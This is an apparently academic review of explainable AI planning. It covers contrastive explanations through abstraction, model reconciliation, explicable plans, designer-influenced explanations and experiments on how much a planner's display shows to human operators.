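When the plan the user wanted is possible but worse than the planner's, the user may want to know the cause. Suppose a user asks why a planner sent Truck 1 instead of Truck 2, and the planner finds that Truck 2 takes longer. The answer "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" describes the difference but doesn't explain it. If the planner ignores the weight limit on a bridge and the two trucks then take equally long, the weight limit is a cause.

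This example comes from *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, a 2026 conference paper by Krarup, Coles and colleagues. They use "abstraction" to mean a version of a task with a detail removed. Every plan for the original task still works in the abstraction, which may also allow new plans.

They use two numbers to judge whether an abstraction makes a good explanation. Let $\pi$ be the plan for the original task and $\pi^c$ the plan under the user's constraint $c$. Let $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi^c_\alpha$ be the corresponding plans after abstraction $\alpha$. If $M$ is the total cost of a plan and $D$ is the difference between two totals, then

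$$\text{Conv} = 1 - \frac{D(\pi_\alpha, \pi^c_\alpha)}{D(\pi, \pi^c)}, \qquad \text{Pert} = \frac{D(\pi, \pi_\alpha)}{M(\pi)}$$

Convergence is the share of the original difference that disappears. Perturbation measures how much the abstraction changes the cost of the original task's plan. The best explanations have a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, because they account for the whole difference without changing that cost.

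Suppose the delivery robot's user asks "why not A?", so the constraint is that the robot must take A. The original difference is 24 − 18 = 6. Suppose also that boxes in the corridor account for 0.3 of the 0.5 expected collisions on A.

| Detail removed | Best total without the constraint | Total for A | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private rooms | 16 (B) | 20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
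| All collisions | 14 (A) | 14 | 1 | 0.22 |
| The boxes on A | 18 (A or B) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Travel time | 2 (C) | 14 | −1 | 0.89 |

The boxes are the best explanation, and the user can act on it by moving them. Removing all collisions also closes the gap, but it changes the task so much that A beats the original plan. The last row shows a flaw in the definition. Ignoring travel time widens the gap, which makes convergence negative, although Krarup and colleagues argue that this can't happen because the fraction in the first formula can't be more than 1.

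### How people explain the difference

To see whether people explain plans in this way, the researchers gave 20 participants four planning tasks and asked them to explain eight differences. In some cases the constraint made the plan longer, and in others it ruled out every plan. One task concerned a truck delivering meat that would spoil after 21 minutes without refrigeration. The others were about a satellite, a construction project and a planetary rover.

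Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described a difference. The researchers matched 151 of the 160 to at least one abstraction. They found 265 mentions of a detail whose removal they could test, with these results.

| Effect of removing the detail | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Removes the whole difference and leaves the original cost unchanged | 127 |
| Removes the whole difference but changes the original cost | 32 |
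| Removes part of the difference | 58 |
| Removes none of the difference | 48 |

The researchers had expected people to give a single reason. Only 71 of the 151 explanations did so, which did not significantly support that expectation ($p = 0.26$), and 37 gave three or more reasons. The researchers still recommend that automatic explanations be minimal, which may be good advice even though most participants didn't explain things that way.

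The finding that 94 per cent of explanations matched an abstraction is weaker than it sounds. Almost any reason that mentions a rule, a duration or a resource from the task description counts as a match, so it would be hard to write an explanation that didn't match. The statistical tests compared each result with an even chance, but the researchers concede that some outcomes may have been more likely from the start. They also counted all 160 explanations separately, although each participant wrote eight.

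The 48 mentions that explained nothing are more informative. When asked why a satellite took longer with a different instrument, many people blamed the time needed to switch on or calibrate a second one. The satellite could do these steps while it was doing other things, so they added no delay. An explanation that resembles what people would say can therefore be wrong, and a program that tests each detail can avoid this mistake. The study asked people to write explanations, not to use them, so its results don't show which ones help.

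### Rules and preferences for a language-model planner

People can tell a language model in ordinary words what they want from a plan, but they usually have to check the result themselves. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which users label each wish as a hard rule or a soft preference. For a family holiday, a hard rule might be that the children wear flotation devices in the water, and a soft preference might be a relaxed pace.

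A language model writes three plans. Other language models translate the hard rules and each plan into a formal notation, and a model checker tests every state of the plan against the rules and lists the rules that the plan breaks. For the soft preferences, a language model rates each plan from one to five stars and writes a justification.

Twelve everyday users tried the full system and three reduced versions, which had only hard rules, only soft preferences or neither. They rated the full system as significantly more useful and satisfying than the version with neither ($p = 0.0003$ and $p = 0.005$) and the version with only hard rules. Their ratings of the full system and the version with only soft preferences did not differ significantly, although they needed fewer corrections with the full system.

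The star ratings were unpopular, and some users doubted them. One asked how a plan could have five stars when it broke hard rules. This can happen because the language model assigns stars based only on the soft preferences. Five participants said the explanations of soft preferences had little influence on which plan they chose, and five found them wordy or more like opinions than explanations. Six professionals who tried the system on their own work, including a construction superintendent and an accountant, preferred the list of broken rules because it showed them what to fix. Two of them wanted to see the list before the plan. Like a single total cost, a star rating doesn't show which wish the plan failed to satisfy.

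A list of broken rules can be wrong if the system mistranslates the user's rules into formal notation. In one case, the rule that the cook must receive a snack during cooking became a rule that someone must give the cook a snack at some point, so a plan with a snack after dinner would pass. The system translates each rule back into ordinary words so that users can catch such errors, but six of the everyday users still encountered mistranslated rules or missed violations. These frustrated them more than failures on soft preferences did. Some of the professionals' rules, such as a budget limit of $3,500, couldn't be written in the formal notation.

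### Plans outside the original request

Labelling a wish as hard or soft doesn't record what the user would accept in exchange for giving it up. If a user asks for delivery within 12 minutes, a planner that treats this as a rule will return plan A. The user might have preferred plan B, which takes four minutes longer and has far fewer expected collisions, but the planner doesn't show it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, study this problem with travel and shopping requests. In their main example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept a lower rating for much cheaper meals. A revised request can include such an exchange in the form

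$$c_i \lor (c_i^- \land c_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the original condition, $c_i^-$ is a looser version of it, and $c_j$ is something the user gets in return. For the delivery robot, the full condition could be "within 12 minutes, or within 15 if there are at most 0.2 expected collisions". Both A and B satisfy this, so the choice between them can depend on the user's other preferences.

Zhang and colleagues tested language-model agents that could revise a request before planning, by asking the user questions or showing them plans to judge. Each answer or judgement used part of a fixed budget. The simulated users had hidden preferences that determined which plans they would accept. The table gives results for 88 travel requests, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as both the agent and the planner. The middle column gives more weight to plans that the user feels strongly about.

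| Request given to the planner | Acceptable plans it allowed | Requests that ended in an acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 12% |
| Revised after asking about preferences | 9.6% | 22% |
| Revised after showing plans outside the request | 43.6% | 35% |
| Original plus one suitable exchange | 53.8% | 55% |

Showing plans worked better than asking, which fits the idea that people can recognise an acceptable trade-off but can't describe it beforehand. But the revised requests allowed many plans that the user would reject. Agents using the same model with no prescribed strategy did about as well in the end, with acceptable plans for 31 to 36 per cent of requests.

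These percentages don't show how often real requests exclude good plans, because Zhang and colleagues built every test case around an exchange that the user would accept but hadn't mentioned, and discarded cases where they couldn't verify one. They also checked the simulated users against 20 people, who chose between plans on behalf of a described traveller. The majority agreed with the simulation in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other. However, the participants were judging someone else's preferences. The simulated preferences also never changed, whereas real users may change their minds as they look at plans, as well as discover what they already wanted.

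### When a question reveals an unstated goal

Some of the everyday users in Lee and colleagues' study worked out what they wanted by looking at plans. Five of them turned a soft preference into a hard rule after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy it well enough. The professionals had trouble listing their rules in advance because they followed many of them out of habit. They may not think of such a rule until they see a plan that breaks it.

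The system still shouldn't treat every question as a new goal. Krarup and colleagues point out in a 2021 paper that a system can't know why a user is asking. The user may be puzzled by an action or just curious. The user's response to the answer is better evidence. If they ask why the robot crosses a private room, learn that C takes six minutes longer, and accept B, nothing suggests that the planner's goals were wrong.

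If they still want C, they may not believe the predicted times, in which case the disagreement is about the planner's model. If they accept the predictions and a minute has a weight of 1, their weight for a private room must be above 6, or C must have some advantage that the objective function leaves out. For example, people may be taking an exam in the room today. The system could ask whether they would still choose C if the room were empty.

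When the user's alternative has a lower total than the original plan, their preference for it adds no information about their goals, because the planner would have chosen that alternative if it had found it.

The system also has to decide which preference to record when a user chooses C. The user might want the robot never to enter a private room, or might give each room a weight of 10, and both preferences lead to C on this delivery. To tell them apart, the system could show the user another delivery, where avoiding one private room takes 40 minutes longer. A user with a strict rule would accept the detour, while a user with a weight of 10 would send the robot through the room.

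## When the user's picture of the planner is wrong

A user who asks why the robot takes route B instead of route A may have different priorities from the planner, or may share its priorities but have a fact wrong, such as how many collisions the planner predicts on A. Model reconciliation is a method for working out which of a user's mistakes to correct so that the plan makes sense to them.

### Finding the smallest correction

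Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They objected that earlier programs justified a plan only by the planner's own model, which helps few people other than experts who know that model. Their program uses two models: the planner's own, $M^R$, and an estimate of the user's picture of it, $M^H$. Each model includes the starting state, the goal condition, and the actions' effects and costs.

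One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off, so the tuck looks like wasted effort. Telling them one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the plan look sensible.

Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The planner's plan $\pi^*$ is the best one according to $M^R$. An explanation is a set of corrections, each of which replaces something in the user's model with what the planner's model has in its place. If $\widehat{M}$ is the user's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

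$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

After a complete explanation, no other plan looks better to the user than the planner's. A minimal complete explanation is a complete explanation with the fewest possible corrections.

To find corrections to the user's model that make the planner's plan come out best, the program tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. It solves the planning task again with each corrected model and stops at the first one that works. If the user's model differs from the planner's in ten ways, there are 1,024 combinations. On four block-stacking tasks, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

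In another set of block-stacking tests, two or three corrections out of ten were enough. But on some logistics tasks, a minimal explanation had to cover at least four of the five differences, so the search spared the user at most one correction.

### Correcting a prediction or a weight

Two users might both expect the delivery robot to take A. One knows the weights but thinks A has 0.1 expected collisions. The other knows the predictions but thinks the weights are 1 per minute, 5 per collision and 1 per private room.

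| The user's model | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 collisions on A | 16 | 18 | 22 |
| The same, after correcting A's collisions to 0.5 | 24 | 18 | 22 |
| Weights of 1, 5 and 1 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 20.5 |
| The same, after correcting the collision weight to 20 | 22 | 17 | 22 |

Each user needs only one correction. The first user needs a correction about a projection, and the second needs one about the planner's goals. Neither correction would help the other user.

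The second user still has the room weight wrong. Correcting that weight to 2 and leaving the collision weight at 5 would give routes A and B 16.5 each. This correction also meets the definition of a minimal complete explanation, since no route beats B, but it gives the user no reason to prefer B to A. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) confirms that minimal explanations aren't unique, and reports that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

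The 2017 method can also fail to separate goals from predictions, because it gives each action a single cost. Both users could receive the same correction, that route A costs 24. The correction would be complete for both, but neither would learn whether their mistake was about the building or about the planner's priorities. A designer can avoid this by listing the weights and the predicted quantities as separate entries in the model. This is compatible with reconciliation, since Krarup and colleagues note that preferences and optimisation criteria can count as part of the model.

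### Domain-based and problem-based explanations

Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022), in *VizXP*, classify corrections by the part of the planner's input they concern. A domain-based explanation corrects the user's understanding of the actions' preconditions and effects. A problem-based explanation corrects their understanding of the starting state or the goal condition. Domain-based corrections carry over to other tasks and mostly help novices, but even an expert can misunderstand the starting state or goal of a particular task.

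This classification doesn't match the distinction between goals and projections, as some corrections for the delivery robot show.

| Correction | Type in *VizXP* | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| There are boxes in the corridor on A | Problem-based | Projection |
| Driving at full speed past boxes can cause a collision | Domain-based | Projection |
| The parcel has to reach a different office | Problem-based | Goals |
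| A collision has a weight of 20 | Neither | Goals |

The last row has no type because *VizXP* measures a plan's cost by its number of steps, so there are no weights for a user to get wrong.

The system displays a correction on the user's own plan. One panel shows each action with its preconditions, in red if the user has one wrong and yellow if one is missing. Another shows the state of the world as a map with icons. The text of the explanation appears next to the panels.

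Kumar and colleagues compared this display with text alone. They asked 200 people to plan how to move a package between two cities by truck and plane, and gave them a deliberately wrong description of the task. Some read that planes could land anywhere, when they could land only at hubs, and others read the wrong starting location for the package. To check that participants had absorbed the description, the researchers first had them make a plan that worked under it. The analysis covers the 170 who managed this and paid attention.

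After the correction, people with the visual display answered an average of 5.40 of 7 comprehension questions correctly, compared with 4.76 for people with text ($p = 0.022$). They also repaired their plans successfully more often (70.1 per cent compared with 62.7 per cent), but this difference was not significant ($p = 0.303$). Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly but still failed to repair their plans. The researchers attributed this to typing errors, but people may also understand a correction without seeing everything that follows from it. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much corrections help.

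### Convincing users without informing them

A minimal explanation stops as soon as the plan looks right, which may leave the user with other false beliefs. Suppose a user wrongly thinks that A has 0.1 expected collisions, C takes 15 minutes and private rooms have no weight.

| Corrections so far | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Collisions on A | 20 | 16 | 17 |
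| Collisions on A and the room weight | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Collisions on A and the time on C | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| All three | 24 | 18 | 22 |

Correcting the collisions on A is a minimal complete explanation. But if a colleague later mentions that private rooms have a weight of 2, C will look best and the robot's choice will seem wrong again, even though the user now knows more.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if the plan still looks best no matter which remaining mistakes the user later corrects. Here the shortest monotonic explanation corrects the collisions on A and the time on C. These explanations can be slow to find. On three planetary-rover tasks, the search took about 35 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for a minimal complete explanation.

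Even the monotonic explanation leaves the user believing that private rooms don't matter. Like the user whose screen left out that weight, they will expect the wrong route if B closes.

Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out by pointing to doctors, who tell patients less than they tell other doctors. They add that a designer can weight the corrections so that the program favours the important ones. Kumar and colleagues concede that omissions may lead users to wrong conclusions, but note that people run the same risk when they explain things to each other. This defence seems fair when someone has to approve a single delivery, but someone who works with the robot every day would probably be better off with all three corrections.

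People explaining a plan don't seem to prefer minimal explanations unless asked to be brief. A second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) reported an experiment in which 22 people explained a robot's routes through a disaster site to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 who had no limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10, who were asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimal complete explanations. The maps had few differences, so marking them all took little effort. The experimenters had also shown everyone how to mark changes on a map, so the result doesn't show that people would think of correcting a teammate's map unprompted. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some also compared the route's cost with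 that of other routes.

In a second experiment, 27 people saw a robot's route on a map that might be outdated and judged whether the route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked usually judged correctly. When they got a complete explanation of the robot's best route, the right answer was always "optimal", so anyone inclined to trust the robot would also have done well. More impressively, people also tended to answer correctly when the explanation showed only that the route was possible.

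About 40 per cent of the time, people didn't ask for an explanation even though the route was not the best on their map, and about a third of the time, they asked for one even though it was. The theory assumes that users can work out the best plan in their own model, but these people often couldn't, or weren't sure. Such a user may not notice that a plan conflicts with their beliefs, or be able to tell whether a correction resolves the conflict.

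### Guessing what the user believes

The program can't find the smallest correction without knowing what the user has wrong. The 2017 paper assumes the user's model is known. This was reasonable in the disaster experiments, since rescue teams may start from a shared blueprint, and in the *VizXP* study, where the researchers had supplied the mistakes themselves. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because it is too much work for users to describe everything they believe about a robot.

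*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes conformant explanations, which work for every model the user might plausibly have. They are useful when the program can't tell which model that is. If the delivery robot's user could be either of the two who expect A, the explanation has to include both the 0.5 collisions on A and the collision weight of 20, so either user will hear one thing they already knew. The more uncertain the program is about the user's model, the closer the explanation comes to a full description of the task.

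The assistive-robotics paper instead has a language model predict the user's mistake from their question and the robot's data. This should work well for a question such as "why are you going around an empty corridor?", which shows that the user believes the corridor is empty. Both users could equally well ask "Isn't A quicker?", so the program would do better to ask how risky they think A is.

### When the user is right

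Model reconciliation moves the user's model towards the planner's, whichever is correct. Suppose an operator has seen boxes on route B that the planner's model doesn't include, and rightly expects the robot to avoid that route. The program will then report that B has 0.1 expected collisions. If the operator believes this, the explanation will have replaced a true belief with a false one.

The planner's predictions can be wrong, so a user who disagrees with one isn't necessarily mistaken. But if the planner uses a collision weight of 20, a user who thinks it is 5 is mistaken, even if 20 is a poor choice. A display could therefore state the weight as a fact and present the prediction as a claim, such as "0.1 expected collisions, assuming the corridor is clear", so that the user knows what to dispute.

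The 2017 method at least rules out deliberate lies, because every correction has to agree with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, a planner could justify its plans with statements that contradict its own model.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither the person nor the robot is likely to have a complete model, and uses a language model to turn their conversation into corrections to the person's model or the robot's. A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would test this with people. It would measure how closely both models match the truth as well as each other, because a person and a robot can agree on something false. However, both would start with correct but incomplete information.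 The operator who has seen the boxes could share that fact, but nobody would have to work out which of two conflicting claims to believe.

### Taking the route the user expects

Instead of correcting the user, the robot can do what they expect. Researchers call a plan explicable if it makes sense according to the user's model. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, look for the plan $\pi$ that minimises

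$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi^H)$$

where $\pi^H$ is the plan the user expects, $\text{dist}$ measures how different the two plans are, and $\alpha$ says how much that difference matters. For the user who thinks A has 0.1 collisions, let the distance be how much worse a route looks than A. The scores are then 24 for A, $18 + 2\alpha$ for B and $22 + 6\alpha$ for C. If $\alpha$ is above 3, the robot takes A. The user sees nothing odd, but the robot has taken the worst of the three routes and the user still thinks A is safe.

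A planner has more reason to meet users' expectations when they reflect something missing from its goals. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to darken a bright room, and its optimal plan is to break the light bulbs. People would rightly expect it to close the blinds or switch off the lights.

Zhang and colleagues have a program learn which plans make sense to people, rather than assume that it already knows the user's model. They ask people to label each action in some sample plans with the task it seems to serve, or to leave it blank if it makes no sense. The program learns to predict these labels and prefers plans with few blanks. In simulated tests with a rover, its plans were up to 12 per cent longer than an ordinary planner's. In a test with a real robot, 13 people watched it build towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavier and took more effort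 to lift. They rated the program's plans 9.65 out of 10 for being easy to understand, and the plans that took the least effort 6.92. The least-effort plans probably looked strange because people couldn't see which blocks were heavy, so marking those blocks might have helped as much without making the robot lift them.

The two approaches can also work together. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose a plan and a set of corrections $E$ together, minimising

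$$|E| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right)$$

$|E|$ is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is how much more the plan costs than the planner's best one. A higher $\alpha$ now favours explaining. For the same user, B needs one correction and scores 1, while A needs none and scores $6\alpha$, so the robot chooses B and explains it when $\alpha > 1/6$.

In the disaster task, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Compromise routes had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and fully explicable routes had an average cost of 16. These averages come from different sets of maps, so they allow only a rough comparison. If rubble blocks the route the user expects, the robot has to explain the blockage whatever it does next.

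A less obvious drawback of the compromise is that the user may wrongly conclude that no better plan exists. The method requires the chosen plan to look best to the user after the corrections, even when the planner has a better one.

### The designer's goals

A user can know the planner's weights and predictions exactly and still not know why the robot behaves as it does. Suppose the building's owner puts the boxes in the corridor on route A so that the robot will take route B, past an advertising screen. The planner has no goal about the screen and takes B because it has the lowest total. Every correction in model reconciliation would be true, but the user still wouldn't learn about the owner's motive.

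Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, argue that such explanations can mislead by directing attention to the robot and away from the person who arranged its surroundings. They extend model reconciliation to include the designer, who may have shaped the robot, the environment or both. Their explanation has three parts:

- corrections that make the robot's plan the best one in the user's model, as before
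- any further corrections needed to show that every best plan achieves the designer's goal
- a change to something the designer controls, after which at least one best plan would not achieve it

For the delivery robot, the third part could be the boxes. If they cause as many of A's expected collisions as in the earlier example, removing them would let the robot avoid the screen without making its plan any worse. This part doesn't always exist, because the robot might have passed the screen however the owner arranged the building.

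A designer with something to hide is unlikely to provide such an explanation, so Caglar and colleagues imagine an outside program that works for the user. The program would have to guess the designer's goal. Their method takes that guess and a list of what the designer controls as given, but both would be hard to obtain in practice. If the guess were wrong, the program could accuse an owner who had only run out of storage space.

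They tested the explanations on 120 people, in three groups of 40. Each person helped robots reach a flag in six scenarios, and each robot recommended a route lined with advertisements. Each advertisement added four seconds. Participants received a fixed payment, so avoiding the advertisements raised their hourly pay. One group received no explanations, one received explanations of the robot's choice, and the third received those explanations and also read about the designer, for example that "the designer's goal is for the robot to pass by the ads" and how the designer had achieved this.

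In the scenarios with two routes, people who had read only about the robot chose the route without advertisements 55.8 per cent of the time. Those who had also read about the designer chose it 18.3 per cent of the time, the lowest of the three groups. They also trusted both the robot and the designer more than people without explanations, with average trust in the designer at 0.77 compared with 0.65.

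The participants' comments suggest that they understood the designer's goal and then adopted it. One wrote that passing the advertisements was the designer's wish and that choosing otherwise might mean "failing the brief". Caglar and colleagues think a few seconds of advertising was too small an inconvenience to make people resist. The setting probably mattered too, because the designers were the researchers paying the participants, and a statement of their goal could easily sound like an instruction. People might react differently if an independent program told them what a building's owner wanted, especially if the owner's aim took up more than a few seconds of their time.

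## Experiments on giving operators goals, reasons and projections

In many human-factors experiments, an automated planner recommends a plan, a person accepts or rejects it, and the experimenters vary how much the display shows. Many displays follow Chen and colleagues' three levels, with goals and proposed actions at level 1, reasons at level 2 and projections at level 3. Some recommendations are bad, so the experimenters can measure whether showing more information helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

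### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical task. On each of 120 missions, the participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. A map shows each vehicle's path and three figures: its travel time to the area, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three. Another window shows the weight of each figure in that mission, such as 20 per cent for time and 40 per cent each for discoverability and fuel.

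Hazards complicate the choice. A thunderstorm on a vehicle's path might add 10 to its fuel use, while a storm elsewhere has no effect. A program called the Recommender is supposed to take all this into account. It proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. The participant has 60 seconds to choose a plan and to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

These weights work differently from the delivery robot's. In effect, a vehicle gets the full weight of every figure on which it is better, however small the margin, and the vehicle with the higher total is the right choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

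| Figure | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 without the storm | Vehicle 2 with the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20% | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Discoverability | 40% | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Fuel | 40% | 50 | 44 | 54 |

With the storm on vehicle 2's path, vehicle 2 is better only on time, so it scores 20 per cent and vehicle 1 scores 80. If the Recommender overlooks the storm, it gives vehicle 2 the weight for both time and fuel, 60 per cent in all, and recommends the wrong vehicle. If it adds 8 for the storm instead of 10, it still recommends the right vehicle, although the information it gives is wrong.

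Gegoff and colleagues compared two displays. The medium display labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each figure and drew a bar for each final score. The high display also showed how the Recommender had calculated each score, with a symbol for any hazard it had included and the amount added or subtracted. In the invented mission, someone with the medium display would see a fuel bar of 44 for vehicle 2 and have to work out from the map that this was too low. With the high display, they could see that the bar had no storm symbol.

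Gegoff and colleagues describe the medium display as levels 1 and 2, and the high display as all three levels. But both groups saw the final scores for time and fuel, which are already projections. The high display added the working behind those projections. Both groups also saw the weights, and the Recommender's mistakes were always about hazards. Because the weights were never wrong, the experiment tested only whether people could catch a wrong prediction.

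### Results from the vehicle task

Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 students and local residents. Each used one of the two displays, with a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions.

| Measure | Medium display | High display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good advice and judged the information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
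| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

All four differences were significant. The displays did not significantly affect trust, confidence in correct decisions or how often people rejected bad advice.

With the medium display, the score in the first row was lower when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the high display, reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller display stopped people from rejecting good advice just because the program often made mistakes. However, people got no credit for choosing the right vehicle if they misjudged the information, and the high display made errors in the information much easier to spot. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people judging the information better.

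People using the high display rejected 76 per cent of the bad advice from the less reliable Recommender, but 65 per cent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked less when the program was usually right. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak, because the reported p-value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test and the interaction between display and reliability was not significant ($p = 0.12$). Still, people accepted about a third of the more reliable Recommender's bad advice with either display.

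In earlier studies, people managed a team of air, ground and sea vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) showed every participant three displays: basic plans, plans with reasons, and plans with reasons, projections and uncertainty. The planning program offered a first and a second choice for each mission. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the participants, who were college students, were best at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice with the fullest display. They also trusted the program more as the display showed more, without responding more slowly or having a heavier workload.

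A follow-up by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, compared displays that gave reasons, reasons and projections, or reasons, projections and uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload did not rise, but people took significantly longer to respond.

Fuller displays left decision times unchanged in one experiment, lengthened them in another and shortened them in a third. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster times in their experiment to its icons and graphs, since other studies have mostly used text. That seems plausible, because a missing storm symbol is quicker to notice than a missing clause in a paragraph. But none of these experiments compared text and graphics directly.

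### Agreeing more often

A display can lead people to make more correct decisions overall but catch fewer of the planner's mistakes. Suppose a planner gives good advice on 80 of 100 missions, and people respond as in this invented example.

| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 88% | 92% |
| Bad advice rejected | 70% | 62% |
| Correct decisions in 100 missions | 84.4 | 86.0 |
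| Bad plans accepted in 100 missions | 6.0 | 7.6 |

To separate the ability to judge advice from the tendency to agree with it, researchers use two measures from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of good advice a person accepts and $F$ is the share of bad advice they accept, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. A higher $d'$ means that the person is better at telling good advice from bad, and a more negative $c$ means that they lean more towards agreeing. In the example, $d'$ is about 1.7 with either display, while $c$ falls from −0.33 to −0.55 with the fuller one. People therefore agree more often with the fuller display but are no better at judging the advice. Agreeing more often helps here because most of the advice is good.

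In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their own experiments that used the vehicle task. On average, people with fuller displays had a higher $d'$, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. They were also more inclined to agree with the program, though this alone would not have raised $d'$. The whole improvement in $d'$ came from accepting more of the good advice, as they were no better at rejecting bad advice.

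This is disappointing if the operator's job is to stop bad plans. One possible reason is that a mistaken recommendation comes with graphics as convincing as those for a correct one. The high display outlines the better score in green, and when the Recommender miscalculates, the outline may go around the wrong bar.

Sukkerd and colleagues' trade-off comparisons did help people reject unsuitable routes. This may be because the planner's weights were wrong but the displayed figures were correct, whereas in the vehicle task the displayed figures were wrong. The two experiments also differed in many other ways.

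### Letting operators choose how much to see

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested in two new experiments whether people use advice better if they decide when to see the details. They reasoned that someone who asks for information probably expects it to be useful and will read it more carefully. The Recommender was right on 80 per cent of missions. The low display showed how the Recommender ranked the three weights, and the high display added its scores, its comparison of the vehicles and the hazards it had considered.

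In the first experiment, 73 undergraduates completed 50 missions with each display, in mixed order, and another 50 for which they chose the display. They had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared. When they could choose, they picked the high display only 39 per cent of the time, although it took no longer to load. Twelve people never picked it, and four always did.

People tended to pick the high display for missions they expected to be hard. They had rated the difficulty of those missions at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes had no significant effect. People picked the high display on 40 per cent of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and on 37 per cent of the rest.

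| | Low display | Own choice | High display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| Tendency to agree, $c$ | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.48 |

There was no significant difference in $d'$, rejection of bad advice or decision time. Participants reported more workload when they had to choose a display.

The second experiment, with 88 undergraduates, removed the six-second preview and put each display in its own block of missions. People asked for the high display 43 per cent of the time. They accepted more good advice with the high display than with the low one, and decided faster. When they could choose, they were no more accurate than with the high display throughout, but they trusted the Recommender more than with the low display.

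Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may be poor at judging when they need more information. The first experiment made that judgement especially hard, because participants had to choose before they saw the advice. They could guess that a mission with two equally weighted figures would be difficult, but they could not know that the Recommender would fail to account for a storm. If the program could detect its own likely errors, warning participants about them might work better than offering a choice of display.

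Letting people choose when to see details may still save time. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people who could request details when they wanted them decided faster than people who had to step through everything in a fixed order. Those who could choose requested details on 68 per cent of trials, reported higher trust and were about as accurate.

### The pattern across studies

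*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed experiments on safety-critical work published up to January 2021. The search found 1,575 different papers, 17 of which met the review's criteria. About half of the 17 concerned military tasks.

The clearest benefits came when people had to respond to a proposal, as in the vehicle task. In three studies, people with more information accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones. The results for rejecting bad proposals were more favorable than those in Tatasciore and colleagues' later pooled analysis. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), which also used a program called the Recommender, greater transparency made decisions more accurate. No study of proposals found higher workload, but response times rose in some and fell in others.

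The results were also mostly positive when people supervised a system and took over if necessary. When they only watched, there was no clear pattern, and few of those studies measured performance.

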